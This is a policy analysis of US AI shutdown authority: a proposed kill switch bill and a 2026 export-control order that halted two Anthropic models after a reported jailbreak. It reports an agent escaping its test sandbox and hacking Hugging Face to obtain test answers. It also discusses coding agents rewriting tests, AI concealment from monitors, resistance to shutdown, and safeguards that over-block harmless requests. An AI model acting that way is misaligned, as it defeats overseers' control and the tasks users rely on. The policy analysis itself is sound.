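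The phrase comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Their corrections range from restrictions on particular users, uses or capabilities to a full shutdown. They advise developers to keep control over access, prepare a response team in advance, and make sure customers have agreed that the developer may interrupt the service, since a developer that fears breaching its contracts may hesitate to act. They exclude open-source models because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

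### When the government could order a halt

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds, and each must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
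- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm. The last is very broad, since a coding agent that rewrites its tests so that faulty code passes could be said to pursue an unintended goal, and agents do this fairly often. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

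But the bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident has happened. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power to halt a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill does not grant that power. It mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the measures that companies might have to be able to take, not when setting out what the Secretary may order. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Secretary would have no clear authority to act until something had gone wrong, whereas the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 without waiting for a crash.

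A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Airlines had the same period to challenge the grounding of the 737 MAX.

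Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and a hearing. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the system. It would hurt the largest developers much less, but the Attorney General could also sue for an injunction.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for bringing the model back. The Secretary could presumably lift an order at any time, but a company would usually have no formal way to request this after making its model safe, because the 48-hour limit on petitions would have passed.

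### Testing the bill on its sponsors' examples

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two recent events. The first is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the breach began during "an internal evaluation" of how well its models could carry out complex attacks. The agent involved combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased model from the company.

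Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, says the test took place in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The agent broke out and hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers, carrying out tens of thousands of actions. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on the congressman's website, says the agent was loose on the internet for four days. The agent also used exposed logins to enter at least four other services.

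This was probably not a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, which the bill excludes, and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others. On the first point, the department could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had plainly left. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. On the second point, the GPT model in the agent might count as a system offered to others, but an order limited to that model could miss the unreleased one.

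An order would probably have come too late anyway, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the agent was loose for only four days. The requirement to have a working switch might have helped more, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed in time to use it.

The second event is the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the Commerce Department to restrict the model under export controls in June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused mass casualties. The department might call the jailbreak a loss of control because Anthropic did not intend the model to give this help, but the model was doing what its users asked. The researchers' work might also count as structured testing. The bill fits this case even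 less well than it fits the breach, although its sponsors present it as a remedy for models with "insufficient guardrails".

Congress could fix these problems by letting the Secretary act when an incident is imminent, adding serious misuse to the list of incidents, and excluding tests only while they stay contained. Adding misuse would be the most controversial change, because most capable models have some jailbreak, and the department would need a standard for deciding which jailbreaks justify a halt.

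### The dispute over the bill

Supporters point out that no federal law requires developers to be able to shut down their models. In the sponsors' announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI calls this a gap that Congress should close before a crisis. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers that can stop their agents will win customers who would otherwise hesitate to rely on them. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters support requiring developers to build a switch, but weaker evidence that they support letting the Secretary of Homeland Security use it.

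Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who can use them, what they shut off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 clearly specifies who can use its kill switch, but the sponsors' examples show how unclear it remains when using it would be justified.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the company could then work only if the company had another way to cut off the machines. This is a good argument for testing the switch regularly and keeping it out of the model's reach, but it only weakly supports having no switch at all. A more practical worry is that attackers could break into the shutdown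 mechanism and turn off a model that hospitals or banks depend on.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects some opposition because the required functions are costly and hard to build. She also says some companies are already asking for similar controls in their contracts with AI suppliers, so part of the market may adopt them without a law.

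By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but his party will control the new House.

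According to Broadband Breakfast, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would oversee the most capable models through risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its account mentions no power to halt a model. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding obligations in those three areas. A state law requiring a kill switch might survive, but the bill could block California's plan to have outside organisations verify the switch. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws.

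In Britain, a 2026 amendment on emergency shutdowns targets data centres. Because a data centre can cut off the machines running a model, this power could stop an open-weight model that its developer has no control over, at least when it runs on a large scale. It could also take down unrelated services in the same building, and it would not affect copies on private computers or in other countries.

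## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US government halted two AI models without such a law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

### From launch to return

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

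A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and their findings reached the government. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays Politico's account of a tense day of calls between Amodei and officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the Commerce Department gave the company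 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls.

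### How a nationality rule became a worldwide halt

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio as well as one in Paris. US citizens and permanent residents remained free to use both models.

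A provider can estimate users' locations from their internet addresses, but not their nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once, so it suspended access for everyone.

The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that controls on foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

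HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that information, a provider might be able to keep serving Americans under the next such order. Those users could include criminals who know the jailbreak.

### The dispute over the evidence

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and so not a neutral source, gave the fullest early account of the government's side, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused,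 and the administration acted "reluctantly".

Semafor's source gave another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The department has not published that evaluation.

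Anthropic, also an interested party, says that in the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities but wrote exploit code for only one. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It says that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

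Anthropic says it had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. In its view, the jailbreak got some of these requests through but did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. The company distinguishes a minor bypass like this from a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Outside experts largely supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom the company asked to review the report, concluded that the jailbreak produced work that defenders need every day. Her judgement carries a little less weight because Anthropic chose her, but about 100 cybersecurity professionals also signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting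 flaws but "not uniquely good".

The two sides' accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Anthropic could have declined to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the finding trivial, and officials could have seen that refusal as reckless. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from the company or people it consulted.

### What changed before Fable 5 came back

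Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the change also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris had predicted roughly this, writing that any fix "would only weaken the model for defense".

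The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. It might score higher on ease of use, since it needed no elaborate prompting.

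The government published no comparable standard. In the statement quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks of the technology reaching a forbidden user or use. Another developer could not tell from this whether the classifier, the commitments or something else had satisfied the department.

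### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations. It sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

A product safety regulator such as the FAA judges whether an aircraft is safe to fly, whoever owns it. In export control, BIS instead considers who might obtain a technology and what they might do with it, so Lutnick did not need to find that Fable 5 was defective.

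Lutnick cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited the power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing that risk, but they know of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

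Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but distinguished three things it might control. Model weights fit the framework best because they are the technology itself, but a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers. A model's answers might be covered if they contained information necessary to develop or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. Ordinary access to the running model is the hardest to fit within the framework.

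BIS itself had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was insufficient.

The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can transfer the technology, access to the model might count as a release of that technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner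 in the United States as a deemed export. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

Even on the government's reading, the export regulations would be of little use against an open-weight model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before these events, explains that the regulations generally do not cover published software.

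Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the company invoked the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance. The department lifted the controls a week later, before a court ruled on that argument.

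As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a court decision settling the matter, a general rule on hosted models or a second order of this kind, though these letters are private, so a second one could exist. But the threat of another order may now do much to make companies cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

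### Effects on users and allies

Legion said the loss of access had badly affected its Canadian teams and was making it less viable as a business. Little other harm is documented. The models were three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. There may have been exceptions, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some business software switches to the newest model automatically.

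Politicians in allied countries reacted strongly. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". According to Cavendish Consulting, British MPs from several parties proposed requiring a national strategy on digital sovereignty within 12 months.

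This movement began before the order. On 3 June, the European Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty, including a law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years (Fortune, 2026). But the order gave supporters a much better example than they had before.

### The order and the six questions

1. Who may order a halt? The Commerce Secretary, through an agency that specialises in exports. Kessler said the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

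2. What triggers it? In law, a risk that the technology will reach the wrong foreigners. In this case the risk arose from one reported jailbreak.

3. What evidence does the authority need? None that it has to publish. Kessler said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought rather well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

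4. How far and how fast does the order reach? To every foreign person, at once. In practice it stopped both models worldwide the same evening, a much wider reach than the FAA's order against the 737 MAX had.

5. Who reviews it? Courts, but only narrowly. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, most of the usual law on challenging agency decisions does not apply to export controls, so a challenger mainly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate.

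6. How does the product return to use? Through a private settlement. Anthropic could also have applied for licences, though hardly one for each foreign user.

### Speed against due process

Supporters of a power to halt can take some encouragement from the episode. The government stopped a model within hours, and the model returned less than three weeks later with a new safeguard and a promise of closer testing. Speed would matter in a real emergency, because people can quickly share a jailbreak prompt online. If the officials' fears had been right, leaving Fable 5 running while Anthropic spent two weeks on a fix would have been a serious mistake.

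But no public evidence shows that the halt prevented an attack, and Anthropic might have built the same classifier with the model still online. The halt also did not test what happens when a company refuses to comply.

The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is the hardest part to defend as proportionate. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 was already restricted to selected organisations, many of which were using it to find and repair flaws. Lutnick could have exempted those partners in the first letter, as he partly did in the second. If officials suspected Chinese access, that would explain the wider order, but they have not publicly made that case.

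Without published reasons, observers also could not rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

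On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask the department whether it would send such letters to other developers and whether a general control would go through public rulemaking (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026). One of the four was Lieu, whose own bill would send disputes to a federal appeals court.

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes an independent agency with a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written determination within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, which has about 30 staff, so it would need far more money before it could check a disputed claim in three days. A dangerous model could also stay online throughout the 72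 hours. Issuing an immediate order and publishing the reasons with it, as the FAA does, would avoid that delay.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* proposes a process modeled on how software companies handle security flaws. The government would disclose the jailbreak to the developer confidentially, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix failed. This process suits the Amazon finding well, but it would be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals were already using. Maldonado allows an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe.

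The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes all licensing but considers the June process worse than a formal licensing regime created by Congress, because such a regime would at least provide public reasons and a way to appeal.

### If rival models can do the same

Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American hosted model, that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same capability. Otherwise, Maldonado argues, attackers will switch models. They may switch to a downloaded open-weight model, whose use nobody can monitor the way Anthropic monitors Fable 5.

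This argument is strong when applied to what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little, while defenders lost a useful tool.

Comparison with rival models is weaker as a general rule. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Officials who learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards had reason to ask what else it might allow, and testing rival models on the flaws already found could not fully answer that. A strict rule would also let two companies with equally dangerous models each cite the other's to keep its own in use. If two competitors' aircraft were equally unsafe, the FAA would ground both.

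The capabilities of rival models are therefore more useful for judging how urgent and broad an order should be than for deciding whether to issue one. In June, they were a reason to repair Fable 5 quickly and to give its competitors the same scrutiny.
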